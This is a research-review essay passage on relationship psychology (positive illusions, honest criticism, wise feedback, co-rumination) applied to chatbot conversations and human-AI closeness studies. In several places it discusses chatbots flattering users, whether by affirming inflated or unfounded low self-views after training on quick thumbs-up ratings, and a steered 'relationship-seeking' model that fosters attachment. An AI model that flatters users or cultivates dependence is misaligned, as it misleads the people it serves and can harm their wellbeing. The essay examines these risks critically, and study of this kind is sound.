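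*The Benefits of Positive Illusions* (Murray, Holmes and Griffin, 1996) makes the best case for favourable perception. The study included 98 dating couples and 82 other couples, most of them married and some engaged or living together. Participants rated themselves, their partner, the typical partner and their ideal partner on 21 qualities, such as patience and moodiness. The researchers used each person's self-ratings as the benchmark and examined what happened when a partner rated that person more favourably.

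The married group rated their partners higher than the partners rated themselves (6.51 versus 6.24 on a nine-point scale), even though most people already rate themselves generously. People's ideals also influenced how they saw their partners. Those with higher ideals tended to see their own partner more favourably, even after the analysis accounted for the partner's self-ratings. Murray and colleagues imagine a woman who interprets her partner's stubbornness in arguments as integrity.

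People were happier when they idealised their partner, and also when their partner idealised them. The second effect was smaller, with standardised coefficients of about .2 in both groups, but it is the relevant one for deciding how to treat another person. Murray and colleagues suggest that a partner who sees the best in someone makes them feel accepted despite their faults.

They then tested self-verification, the idea that people want partners to share their self-views, by checking whether agreement added to satisfaction beyond the effect of a favourable opinion. It did not. Married people were happier when their spouse thought highly of them, whether or not they shared that opinion. Among dating women, agreement seemed at first to matter, but the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded one woman who was extraordinarily unhappy with her relationship.

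Kwang and Swann answer that most of the 21 qualities concern how someone treats a partner. Few people want to hear from the person they live with that they are distant and childish. On that reading, the two groups of researchers were asking about different things, and a wife might want her husband to think her kinder than she thinks she is but also to know that she is hopeless with money. This is plausible, but Murray's findings would still apply to much of ordinary life, since couples quarrel most often about kindness and patience.

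The study has two other limits. The couples filled in their questionnaires only once, so happiness may have produced the idealisation. A later study by Murray's group followed couples over time, and Scientific American's *Mate Idealization Makes for Happy Early Marriage* reports that people who greatly idealised their spouses had the happiest marriages, at least for the first few years. That is better evidence about the person idealising than about the person being idealised. The data also don't fully support the word "illusion". A woman who rates her husband more highly than he rates himself might be flattering him, or he might be too hard on himself. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely, because people's ratings of their partners followed their own ideals so closely.

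### Seeing faults and still admiring someone

Lisa Neff and Benjamin Karney proposed in 2005 that people can admire a spouse overall while seeing the spouse's particular qualities accurately. A wife may think her husband wonderful and also know that he is untidy and bad at listening. In two studies that followed newlyweds over time, nearly everyone adored their spouse in general, but some saw their spouse's particular qualities much more accurately than others did.

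Wives who saw their husbands' specific qualities more accurately behaved more supportively and felt more in control in the marriage, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *But does Natasha like my books?* (2006). Their accuracy was also associated with whether the couple divorced. The studies found no such pattern for husbands. A plausible reason for the link with support is that a wife who knows her husband dreads public speaking can help him prepare, while one who thinks he is good at everything won't know he needs help.

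Almost all the newlyweds adored each other, so Neff and Karney could not tell what accuracy does without adoration. They also studied people who perceived their partners accurately, not how it feels to be perceived that way.

Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships*, tested that experience directly. They first separated positive bias from tracking accuracy, which earlier studies had often conflated. Positive bias is the average amount by which a partner's ratings of a person exceed the person's self-ratings. Tracking accuracy is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, or how well the partner knows the person's relative strengths and weaknesses. They illustrate the difference with Tom, who rates himself on four traits, and two ways his partner Mary might see him.

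| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Trait 3 | Trait 4 | Positive bias | Tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's view of himself | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Mary, biased and accurate | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Mary, biased and inaccurate | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | +1 | −0.71 |

Both versions of Mary flatter Tom equally on average. The first knows which trait is his weakest and rates him a little higher on everything. The second admires him most for the trait he thinks he lacks.

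For the experiment, 55 couples rated themselves and their partners at separate computers. Each person then spent three minutes looking at a graph that compared their self-ratings on ten traits with what they were told were their partner's ratings of them. The researchers had invented the partner's ratings and randomly assigned people to see ones with high or low accuracy, with or without a positive bias. Accuracy and positive bias each made people feel better about their relationship. The effects added up, so people who received both rated their relationships particularly highly.

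This experiment assigned feedback at random, which makes it better evidence than a survey. But most of the couples were students who had been dating for under two years on average, and the traits concerned warmth and intimacy. The experiment also can't show whether people would still like a partner's generosity after years of living with its consequences.

A third approach concerns the person someone hopes to become. People move towards their ideal self when a close partner sees them, and behaves towards them, in ways that fit that ideal. Stephen Drigotas, Caryl Rusbult and colleagues named this the Michelangelo phenomenon in *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self* (1999), after the sculptor's idea that he was releasing a figure already present in the stone. *The Michelangelo Phenomenon Across Adulthood* gives the example of Tom, who sees Julia as the caring person she would like to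 be and so is more likely to act in ways that bring out her caring side.

Suppose a shy woman wants to become a confident speaker. A husband who only confirms her view of herself will agree that she is shy and answer for her at parties. A husband who flatters her will tell her that she already speaks beautifully. A husband who affirms her ideal will ask her to tell a story she tells well, and listen without interrupting. He can acknowledge that she is still shy while helping her become the speaker she wants to be.

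The four studies by Drigotas and colleagues found strong associations between this kind of affirmation and movement towards the ideal self. *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (2002) also linked it to well-being in people who were dating. These associations could have other explanations. People who are making progress may give their partners some of the credit, and happy people may be more inclined to see progress.

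### Why insecure people doubt praise

Praise works only if the person believes it, and those who most need reassurance often don't. Edward Lemay and Margaret Clark studied one reason in their 2008 paper "Walking on eggshells". According to the abstract quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Does expressing relationship insecurities perpetuate them?*, people who had told a partner about their insecurities came to believe that the partner saw them as vulnerable. They then doubted the partner's sincerity, since someone who thought them fragile might say nice things without meaning them.

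These doubts predicted feeling rejected, which in turn predicted a lower opinion of the partner and further expressions of vulnerability. A person can therefore ask for reassurance, discount it, and ask again. When researchers in the last study led people to think that a new acquaintance saw them as vulnerable, those people became more doubtful about the acquaintance's expressions of emotion. This suggests that believing one is seen as vulnerable can cause doubt even without a history of disappointments.

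Insecurity may also affect how people regard their partner. *Through the looking glass darkly?* (Murray, Holmes and colleagues, 1998) argues that people hold back from seeing virtues in a partner, to protect themselves, until they feel sure that the partner sees virtues in them. Someone who doubts that they are admired may begin to find fault with their partner, which gives the partner less reason to admire them.

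Self-verification offers a different reason why people doubt praise, which is that it seems wrong to them. Ashokkumar and Swann describe research in which people with negative self-views discounted a romantic partner's compliments because they didn't fit what those people believed about themselves. In another study, such people showed signs of threat, including changes in blood pressure, when they received positive feedback. When the feedback was negative, they were alert and ready to engage.

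The way someone thinks about a compliment can make it easier to accept. Denise Marigold, John Holmes and Michael Ross asked people to recall a compliment from their partner and write about why the partner admired them. People with low self-esteem felt happier and thought better of themselves and their relationship, and these effects were still present two weeks later. The task presupposes the admiration, so people spend less effort disputing it. Other researchers found that people with low self-esteem also enjoyed a compliment more when they thought of it concretely, as a remark about something they had done. Thinking about what it implied about their character could bring back the conflict with their self-view.

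Ashokkumar and Swann suggest combining confirmation with praise, for instance by acknowledging that someone has flaws, saying these don't matter, and then pointing to real strengths. They note that the benefits shown so far are short-term, and that psychologists still know little about how to raise self-esteem permanently.

### What this might mean for chatbots

A user who taps a thumbs-up a second after reading a reply is in much the same position as the hurried participants in the 1990 study. The rating may capture their pleasure at the praise but miss their wish for accuracy, which takes longer to form. Consistent with this, Kwang and Swann found that people favoured praise more in their ratings than in their choices. If developers train a chatbot on such ratings, the omission could affect how it later behaves.

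The inference is tentative. The participants in 1990 evaluated descriptions of their personality, while many chatbot replies concern a quarrel or a decision. Users with a good opinion of themselves may still be content with the praise after reflecting on it. It is also unclear whether a chatbot is more like a new date or a spouse in this respect. Users have little reason to fear that it will leave, which might make accuracy more welcome, but it hasn't had years to get to know them.

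A chatbot also shouldn't always grant a user's wish to be seen accurately. Suppose a user writes, "I'm useless, and my boyfriend is right to talk to me the way he does." A model that agrees would confirm her view of herself, and she might well feel understood, but it could also help keep her in the relationship. Ashokkumar and Swann warn that self-verification can lead people to put up with disparaging spouses and exploitative employers, because the treatment matches what they think they deserve. Agreeing with a user's unfounded low opinion of herself is as sycophantic as agreeing with an inflated one, although it doesn't look like flattery.

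Telling her that she is amazing would probably fail as well, since she has just explained why she doesn't believe it. A more promising reply would say that anyone might feel useless after months of being told they were, and then give her a specific fact from the conversation to weigh, such as the two jobs she has kept going since spring. That validates her feeling without agreeing that she is useless. The model would still need grounds for disagreeing, because a low opinion is sometimes correct. If a man calls himself a careless driver after his third crash, he needs someone to agree with him.

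## When does disagreement from someone close help?

A man who has crashed three times needs to hear the truth about his driving, but hearing it may not make him drive better. To find out whether unwelcome opinions help, researchers have to follow people after the conversation and check whether the problem, the relationship or the person's mood improves. They have done this with couples, friends and students, though not all of these studies were about disagreement in the strict sense. For example, a wife who asks her husband to drink less isn't disputing a claim he has made, but he can probably tell that they disagree about how much he should drink.

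### Asking a partner to change

Psychologists call one partner's attempts to change the other "partner regulation". Overall, Fletcher and colleagues (2009), in *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships*, filmed 61 couples while they tried to produce changes in each other. The researchers sorted what people said by whether it was positive or negative, and by whether it raised the problem openly (direct) or worked around it (indirect). A man who is tired of his girlfriend's lateness could bring it up in any of these ways:

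| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gives reasons and looks for solutions: "When you're late I end up eating alone. Could you ring me by six?" | Jokes, reassures or plays the problem down: "You and clocks! Never mind, I love you anyway." |
| Negative | Blames, demands or threatens: "You're selfish. Be here at seven or I'm going out without you." | Appeals to guilt or pity: "Don't worry about me. I'm used to eating alone." |

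Couples thought the direct discussions had gone relatively badly, whether the directness was kind or harsh. But in ratings collected every three months over the next year, people whose partners had been direct reported more change in themselves. The positive-indirect approach seemed successful on the day but predicted no later change.

A likely reason is that someone who hears a joke about clocks doesn't learn that her boyfriend is seriously fed up. Overall and two colleagues, including Chris Sibley, later studied couples' daily lives. They found that partners often failed to notice soft tactics, and that the people who had taken the trouble to be tactful felt less valued afterwards.

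Kind directness had one advantage over harsh directness. The partners of people who had been harsh said that they themselves had changed, but the people who had complained did not reliably see a difference. When people had been direct and positive, the women who had asked for a change saw it too. These findings come from 61 couples who chose their own approach, so couples who can discuss a problem openly may be better at solving problems for other reasons.

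Being asked to change can also hurt. Overall and Fletcher (2010) surveyed 202 people and followed 155 over six months. The more people felt that their partner was trying to change them, the less they believed they matched what the partner wanted. Feeling that they fell short predicted lower satisfaction with the relationship and a lower opinion of themselves. Hostility made the damage worse, while affection and good reasons reduced it. Perceived partner responsiveness includes feeling valued, so a request for change can reduce it even when the person does change.

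A well-handled request for change does not necessarily make a couple happier. *The roles of self-regulation and partner regulation on romantic relationship quality* covers 114 Australian couples, who filled in questionnaires and were filmed discussing an unresolved issue. Constructive efforts to change a partner were unrelated to how either partner rated the relationship, but constructive efforts to change oneself were associated with better ratings from both. The main argument for directness is therefore that it gets problems dealt with.

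### Serious problems and minor ones

Whether confrontation helps depends on how serious the problem is. Gambling debts get worse if nobody confronts them, but a furious argument about a wet towel does more harm than ignoring it. In 2010 James McNulty and Michelle Russell reported on newlyweds they had observed discussing their problems and then followed over time. Among couples with serious problems, those who blamed, gave orders to and rejected each other went on to have more stable and satisfying marriages. Among couples with only minor problems, the same behaviour predicted growing problems and falling satisfaction.

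McNulty, Erin O'Mara and Benjamin Karney found the opposite pattern for generosity. Spouses who made charitable excuses for each other became more satisfied over time if their problems were small. If their problems were severe, their satisfaction fell faster because the problems kept getting worse. It is kind to assume that a husband who snapped at dinner was tired, but dangerous to keep assuming so if he snaps every night.

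Overall and McNulty (2017) bring these findings together in *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?* They distinguish opposition from cooperation, and direct from indirect forms of each. Direct opposition helps when the problem is serious and the partner can change, but it tends to do harm when the partner is too insecure to respond. A softer approach suits minor problems, problems that nobody can fix, and people who become too defensive under criticism to take anything in.

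Hostility still isn't a good habit. *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time* reports three studies that compared people with their own average, so that differences between happy and unhappy couples wouldn't distort the results. With a few exceptions, both partners were more satisfied than usual when negative communication was rarer than usual. McNulty and Russell's troubled couples probably benefited because someone had raised the problem and made clear that it was serious. A spouse can do that without insults, and the results from the 61 filmed couples suggest that this works at least as well.

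The critic's commitment seems to matter too, particularly to people who fear rejection. SiSi Tran and Jeffry Simpson filmed married couples discussing things they wanted to change in each other. Spouses who worried about being abandoned generally felt and behaved worse in these conversations. But if their partner was highly committed to the marriage, they felt more accepted and reacted more constructively.

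### People overestimate the cost of honesty

Most people who avoid a difficult conversation do so because they expect it to go badly. Emma Levine and Taya Cohen tested this expectation in *You can handle the truth* (2018). They randomly assigned people to be completely honest, kind, or simply conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days. Others only imagined doing this and predicted how it would go. Honesty was more pleasant and less harmful to relationships than people expected, and it brought them closer to others. Predictions about kindness did not show the same error.

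Someone who has to be honest for three days can still avoid the worst topics, so Levine and Cohen also ran two laboratory experiments in which they assigned the task. UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* describes how participants answered personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, or gave that person honest negative feedback. Participants again found that the conversations went better than they had predicted, and they had overestimated how badly the other person would react.

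The experiments compare how honest conversations went with how people feared they would go. They don't show that honesty is better than kindness, and a conversation can go better than expected and still be unpleasant.

People also distinguish between truths that someone can use and truths that only hurt. Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie* describes Levine's research on this, using the example of a colleague who asks what you think of his ugly suit. Most people would tell him the truth if his presentation is tomorrow, but they are much more willing to accept a lie if he is about to walk on stage and has nothing else to wear. In another study, people who had to choose between telling a comforting lie and staying silent often preferred silence, but those on the receiving end preferred the lie. The colleague may notice that you avoided mentioning his suit and worry about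 it throughout his talk. A vague reply can have the same problem, since it neither comforts nor informs. These findings are mostly about what people approve of, though, and people can approve of a lie that does them no good.

Le, Chee and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and Perceived Honesty Benefits Relationships Even When Couples Are Not Accurate*, studied 214 couples who had been together for about 15 years on average. Each person privately described two things they wanted their partner to change. The researchers chose the one the person would find most uncomfortable to raise but was still willing to discuss. In the laboratory, people reread their description and then told their partner as much or as little of it as they liked. Observers compared the private and spoken versions to judge how honest each person had been.

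Both partners felt worse after this conversation than after an earlier chat about their day. But the more honest speakers believed they had been, the better both partners felt and the more satisfied they were with the relationship. For each extra point of honesty the listening partners perceived, they were also about half a point more motivated to change, on a seven-point scale. It made no difference whether the partners agreed about how honest the speaker had been.

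Three months later, less of this remained, but partners of the people whom observers had rated as more honest were more satisfied with the relationship. People who felt they had been honest also thought their partner had changed more, but their partners did not report more change. The reverse happened among the harsh couples in 2009, where the person who had received the complaint reported change and the person who had made it didn't see any. Self-reports of change are clearly unreliable when partners disagree like this about whether one of them has changed.

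Le and colleagues expected honesty to work better when the speaker was benevolent and worse when the speaker was blunt, but they found no consistent pattern of either kind. This is weak evidence that delivery hardly matters, because observers rated the speakers' bluntness at an average of only 1.74 out of 5. The researchers suspect that couples were on their best behaviour in front of the camera. Speakers also rated their own honesty at 6.58 out of 7, so the study mostly compares very honest people with slightly less honest ones. The researchers did not assign anyone to be honest. Most of the results held up after they accounted for couples' prior satisfaction, but some of the benefits to the speakers did not.

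Honesty may matter in praise as well as criticism. In *How honesty shapes the personal and interpersonal benefits of gratitude*, Le (2026) asked what appear to be the same couples to keep 14-day diaries about thanking each other. People who expressed gratitude more honestly felt better themselves.

Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, conclude from the wider literature that honesty usually helps relationships. But telling someone you hate their present or their cooking can cause needless hurt, and a small lie may serve the relationship better. They recommend that doctors with bad news ask patients how much they want to know.

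### Criticism with high standards

People who distrust a critic may need to know the critic's motives. In 1999 Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross reported two experiments on how Black and White students respond to criticism of their writing. Each student wrote a letter praising a favourite teacher and later received a critical review of it. Some got the criticism alone, and others got it with general praise. A third group got the criticism and learned that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them.

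When the criticism came alone, Black students suspected the reviewer of more bias than White students did and were less motivated to work on the letter. When the reviewer also mentioned high standards and assured the student that they could meet them, the difference disappeared. Adding praise instead was less effective. In the second experiment, mentioning high standards without the assurance was also less effective. The combination of criticism, high standards and assurance is now known as "wise feedback".

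David Yeager and colleagues tested the idea in a school in 2014. Seventh-grade pupils wrote essays about a personal hero, their teachers added critical comments, and the researchers attached a note to each essay. Half the notes said the teacher had commented because they had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them. The other half said only that the comments were feedback. Among Black pupils, about seven in ten who got the high-expectations note chose to revise their essay, compared with about one in six who got the plain note. The effect on White pupils was smaller. In a second experiment, in which everyone had to revise, the high-expectations note improved the final drafts. Each experiment involved only a few dozen pupils, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

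A page covered in red ink could mean that the teacher cares about the pupil's writing or that she thinks he's stupid. A pupil who has met prejudice at school has good reason to consider the second explanation, and the note rules it out. This fits the research on defensiveness, in which people could look at a failure more calmly after a reminder that someone valued them. It also explains why praise helped less, since a critic who thinks little of someone can still praise a minor part of their work, such as the handwriting.

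Wise feedback differs from flattery only if the assurance that someone can meet the standard is true. The assurance gives false hope to people who have no realistic chance of succeeding, and people who hear it after every mistake will stop believing it. The experiments also tested feedback on essays, which pupils can rewrite, rather than criticism of how they had treated a relative.

### Comfort and reframing

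Often, people who talk about a problem are upset and haven't asked for an opinion. The listener can comfort them or try to reframe the situation, which means helping them see it in a way that hurts less. Reframing is a gentle form of disagreement because it questions how the person interpreted events.

Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé compared comfort with reframing in 2012. Participants watched a distressing film and then talked about it with a listener, who either offered sympathy and comfort or encouraged them to think about the film differently. Comforting replies felt supportive, but only reframing reduced distress. Nils and Rimé took this as evidence against the popular belief that letting feelings out is enough to relieve them.

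Pauw, Kirin and Righetti (2026), in *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?*, studied ongoing troubles, which people may be able to act on, unlike the events in a film. They first asked 993 people in relationships how helpful they would find various responses from their partner when they were upset. In another study, 494 people named a goal that was causing them negative feelings, most often about health or work. A month later, they reported how they felt about the goal, how much progress they had made, and how their partner had responded in the meantime.

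The table below shows four of the seven responses the researchers examined. The last two columns contain standardised coefficients. A positive number means that people whose partners gave more of that response improved more. An asterisk marks results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| What the partner did | Expected helpfulness (1 to 7) | Fall in distress over a month | Progress towards the goal |
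|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the person's feelings | 5.29 | .10 | −.01 |
| Reframed the situation | 5.21 | −.21* | −.09 |
| Helped solve the problem | 5.34 | .24* | .31* |
| Kept returning to the problem and the feelings | 3.95 | −.14* | −.04 |

People expected acceptance, reframing and practical help to be about equally useful, but only practical help was associated with less distress a month later. Accepting someone's feelings, which is close to validation, made no detectable difference to their distress. In a separate survey of 361 people in Dutch couples, those whose partners accepted their feelings thought the partners were good at making them feel better, but those whose partners gave practical advice did not. People may therefore credit a partner for immediate comfort and overlook help that would do more for them in the long run.

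The result for reframing seems to contradict Nils and Rimé. Distress fell on average during the month (from 4.40 to 3.66 on a seven-point scale), so people whose partners reframed more probably improved less than others rather than getting worse. The partners may have done so because the person was still distressed. Pauw and colleagues also suggest that reframing can feel invalidating. "Look on the bright side," for example, can sound like an instruction to stop complaining.

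The studies also differ in what the person could do about the trouble. If someone can't sleep because of an unpaid tax bill, an hour of help with the form is more useful than a new perspective on the bill. If the trouble is in the past, like the film, a new perspective may be all that anyone can offer. This difference would reconcile the two sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. Pauw and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of their original 1,207 participants, many of whom had forgotten their goal or named a different one a month later.

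### Going over problems together

The last row of the table refers to co-rumination, a term the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced in 2002. Friends co-ruminate when they discuss a problem at great length, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dwell on how bad it feels. In a survey of 608 schoolchildren, Rose found that those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

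Rose, Wendy Carlson and Erika Waller then followed 813 pupils over six months. Co-rumination predicted closer friendships among both girls and boys, but it predicted worsening symptoms only among girls. Children with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more, so co-rumination and distress seem to increase each other.

Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy predicts the closeness. But if a girl has the same conversation with her friend every evening, and the friend never questions whether a boy's silence means he despises her, the girl leaves each time with more reasons to believe it. She can feel thoroughly understood and still be worse off. So a high score for perceived partner responsiveness can't show by itself that a conversation helped.

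Rose studied children and adolescents. Friends also have good reasons to talk over problems. In Pauw and colleagues' Dutch survey, people whose partners kept returning to what was bothering them thought those partners were better at helping them achieve their goals. Some of what looks like dwelling to an outsider may be two people working out what to do.

### Conditions for supportive disagreement

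No study here tested supportive disagreement as a whole, so any list of conditions has to combine results from different settings. They suggest that disagreement is most likely to help when:

- the problem is serious enough to get worse if nobody mentions it
- the person can still do something about it
- the speaker says plainly what the problem is and why, without relying on hints
- the person has grounds to believe that the speaker still thinks well of them
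- the conversation moves on to what the person could do next.

The evidence is strongest for the reassurance about regard, because the experiments on wise feedback assigned it at random and Yeager and colleagues measured what pupils did afterwards. The evidence about seriousness is weaker because it comes from couples who chose for themselves how to argue. The evidence for the preference for practical help is largely one month of self-reports.

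The user who skipped her sister's birthday dinner meets most of these conditions. Her sister is hurt now, a phone call might mend things, and a friend could tell her so without thinking less of her. But suppose the sister died soon after the dinner, and the user still lies awake over it ten years later. Telling her that her sister had every right to be hurt would be honest but wouldn't help her. It would be kinder, and possibly just as true, to point out that she missed only one dinner in thirty years.

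The conditions can also conflict. A man who drinks because he is depressed has a serious problem that someone ought to raise, but he may be in no state to respond to criticism. Overall and McNulty's review suggests being gentle with people who can't cope with opposition and direct about problems that can't wait, which leaves it unclear how to approach someone in both situations. If the findings on anxious spouses apply, commitment may help, because he could be surer that the person confronting him isn't about to leave.

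### How a chatbot differs from a partner or friend

Most of the couples in these studies had years of shared history. A husband who hears one hard remark can weigh it against a decade in which his wife looked after him when he was ill and laughed at his jokes. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, but they give the user much less to judge a remark by. The students in the 1999 experiments had no relationship with their reviewer, so a long history can't be essential. They needed a reason to trust the reviewer's motives. A chatbot could state its confidence in a user just as the reviewer did, but the user may suspect that it says this to everyone.

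A partner also has something at stake. A wife who objects to her husband's drinking has to live with him afterwards, and he knows she wouldn't start the argument lightly. Part of what she is telling him is that she is unhappy, which is harder for him to dispute than her account of how much he drinks. A chatbot can offer only reasons, and he can argue with those. Partners can change their own behaviour as well. Shreena Hira and Overall found in 2011 that people saw more improvement in their relationship when they thought their partner was also trying to change. A chatbot isn't part of a user's quarrel with her sister, so it can't help resolve it by changing its own behaviour.

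Having less at stake than a partner could sometimes be an advantage for a chatbot. A husband who calls his wife unreasonable for working late may simply want his dinner, so she has grounds to discount his opinion. A chatbot has no such personal interest, but the company that runs it wants her to come back, which gives her a different reason for doubt.

The filmed couples also knew each other and the events they were arguing about, and the person who received a complaint could answer it. A chatbot usually knows the other person in a dispute only through the user. Whether directness helps depends on how serious the problem is, and that is hard to judge from the user's account alone. "He gets a bit jealous" might refer to a sulk at a party or to a man who checks his girlfriend's phone every night. It is just as hard for the chatbot to tell who ought to change, though a friend who has spent a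 weekend with the couple may have a fair idea.

The largest difference between couples and chatbot users may be time. Couples who were direct with each other in the 2009 study thought their discussions had gone badly, and the change appeared over the following year, while they were still living together and dealing with the problem. Someone who gets an unwelcome reply from a chatbot can close the app and ask a different chatbot.

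## Can a chatbot be a responsive partner?

People put up with unwelcome remarks from a spouse partly because they would hate to lose the marriage. Whether a chatbot can mean anything comparable to its users depends on whether it makes them feel they have a responsive partner, and whether that feeling does for them what it does between people. Experiments show fairly clearly that chatbots can produce the feeling. The evidence on whether it has the same effects is thinner and mostly discouraging.

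### Feeling understood by a chatbot

People confided in computers long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning users' statements into questions. According to Petrova (2026) in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Weizenbaum was surprised that people often spent hours telling it their secrets.

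In *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026), Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva tested whether closeness to a chatbot develops through disclosure and response, as intimacy does in Reis and Shaver's model. Dolan describes their two experiments in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (2026). In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The researchers had told the chatbot to be warm and empathetic or factual and unemotional, or had left it on its default settings. People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it and felt a stronger sense of belonging afterward. Results for the default and factual versions were about the same.

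In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, again in a warm or a factual style. Personal questions led people to disclose more. People who disclosed more saw the chatbot as more responsive, and those who saw it as more responsive felt more connected to it. The depth of the questions affected closeness only through disclosure and perceived responsiveness, and it mattered less than the chatbot's style.

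Because the researchers assigned the style at random, it is safe to say that warmth produced the closeness. The steps in between are less certain, since nobody was assigned to disclose or to feel understood. The warm style also combined several things, including emotional language and a more human manner, and it may have made the chatbot agree with people more.

Some of the feeling also comes from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 AI companion users to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their impressions of it had moved towards their impressions of their own companions. This resembles the projection that Debrot and colleagues found in couples.

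### What changes when people know it is an AI

People generally think AI can't feel or care, and Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that feeling and caring are what make support from other people effective. Knowing that a reply came from a machine might therefore make it less effective as support.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) summarizes an early test by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. AI replies made people feel more heard and better understood, but the AI label lowered the ratings. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova,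 de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that when the labels were true, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by either.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) examines the beginnings of a friendship rather than single replies. The researchers gave 492 students in Germany a written version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering the same questions. Half the question sets were small talk, and half asked about things like a person's most treasured memory. After each answer, the student read the partner's answer, which the researchers had prepared in advance. Real students wrote some of these answers, and Google's PaLM 2, a model already outdated when the study appeared, wrote the others in the voice of invented students.

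To measure closeness, the researchers showed nine pictures of two circles that overlapped more and more, and asked which one fitted the relationship. These are the average scores when everyone believed they were talking to a person:

| | Answers by real students | Answers by PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the one in the second probably isn't. PaLM 2's answers to the personal questions had more words about the self, emotions and other people, and students felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. An invented student has nothing to be embarrassed about, so the model's answers could be more open than those of a real student writing to a stranger.

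In a second study, which used only the personal questions, some students believed that their partner was an AI. They felt less close to their partner than the other students did (3.72 against 4.17), regardless of who had written the answers, and their own answers were about 8% shorter. Their sense of closeness still rose by about a point during the conversation. The article's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which overstates the result. Kleinert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the AI's advantage between the two labels (p = 0.155). There is better evidence that people feel less close to a partner they believe is an AI, though the effect is modest. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* also found a modest effect, with people rating advice as about a quarter of a standard deviation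 less empathic when they thought it came from an AI.

A more important limitation is that none of the partners responded to what the students wrote. The researchers had prepared every answer in advance, so a student who described a parent's death would have read about someone else's treasured memory. Because people became closer anyway, closeness is poor evidence that a partner, human or artificial, has been responsive.

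In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and each time chose a reply from a human or an AI. In the fourth, they used their own experiences. They preferred to hear from humans, but rated the AI replies they did choose as better and more effective at making them feel heard. The ratings are biased, because people who liked the idea of AI support supplied more of the AI ratings. Users of companion apps have also knowingly chosen to talk to an AI, so they may be less inclined to mark a reply down for coming from an AI than students who are assigned one.

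### Does the feeling do people any good?

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student they didn't know. The second texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

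Students who texted a person became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who texted Sam, a chatbot, were in better spirits after their chats, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than students who had kept a journal. Sam did less to reduce loneliness even though its messages contained more empathy than the human ones and it was the better partner by the standard of enacted responsiveness.

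Li suggests that the students who texted Sam missed the chance to give something back. They expressed much less empathy than students with human partners did. But there are simpler explanations. Petrova notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group. A third of the students in the human pairs swapped contact details at the end. Their advantage may have come from gaining a potential friend on campus rather than from anything in the messages. Most of the students in the study also weren't very lonely to start with, and Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

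*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer experiment, but without a human comparison. The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. They made it more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in building a bond, while the least relationship-seeking was cold and formal. They randomly assigned the version, the topic (personal matters or politics), and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

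People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt more connected and better understood, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Telari and colleagues found the same immediate effect. But people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Meanwhile, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which the initial excitement also fades but mutual understanding normally grows along with attachment. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

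After the month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the politics group improved, not that the personal group got worse. However, the people who talked to it once were in a separate study, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

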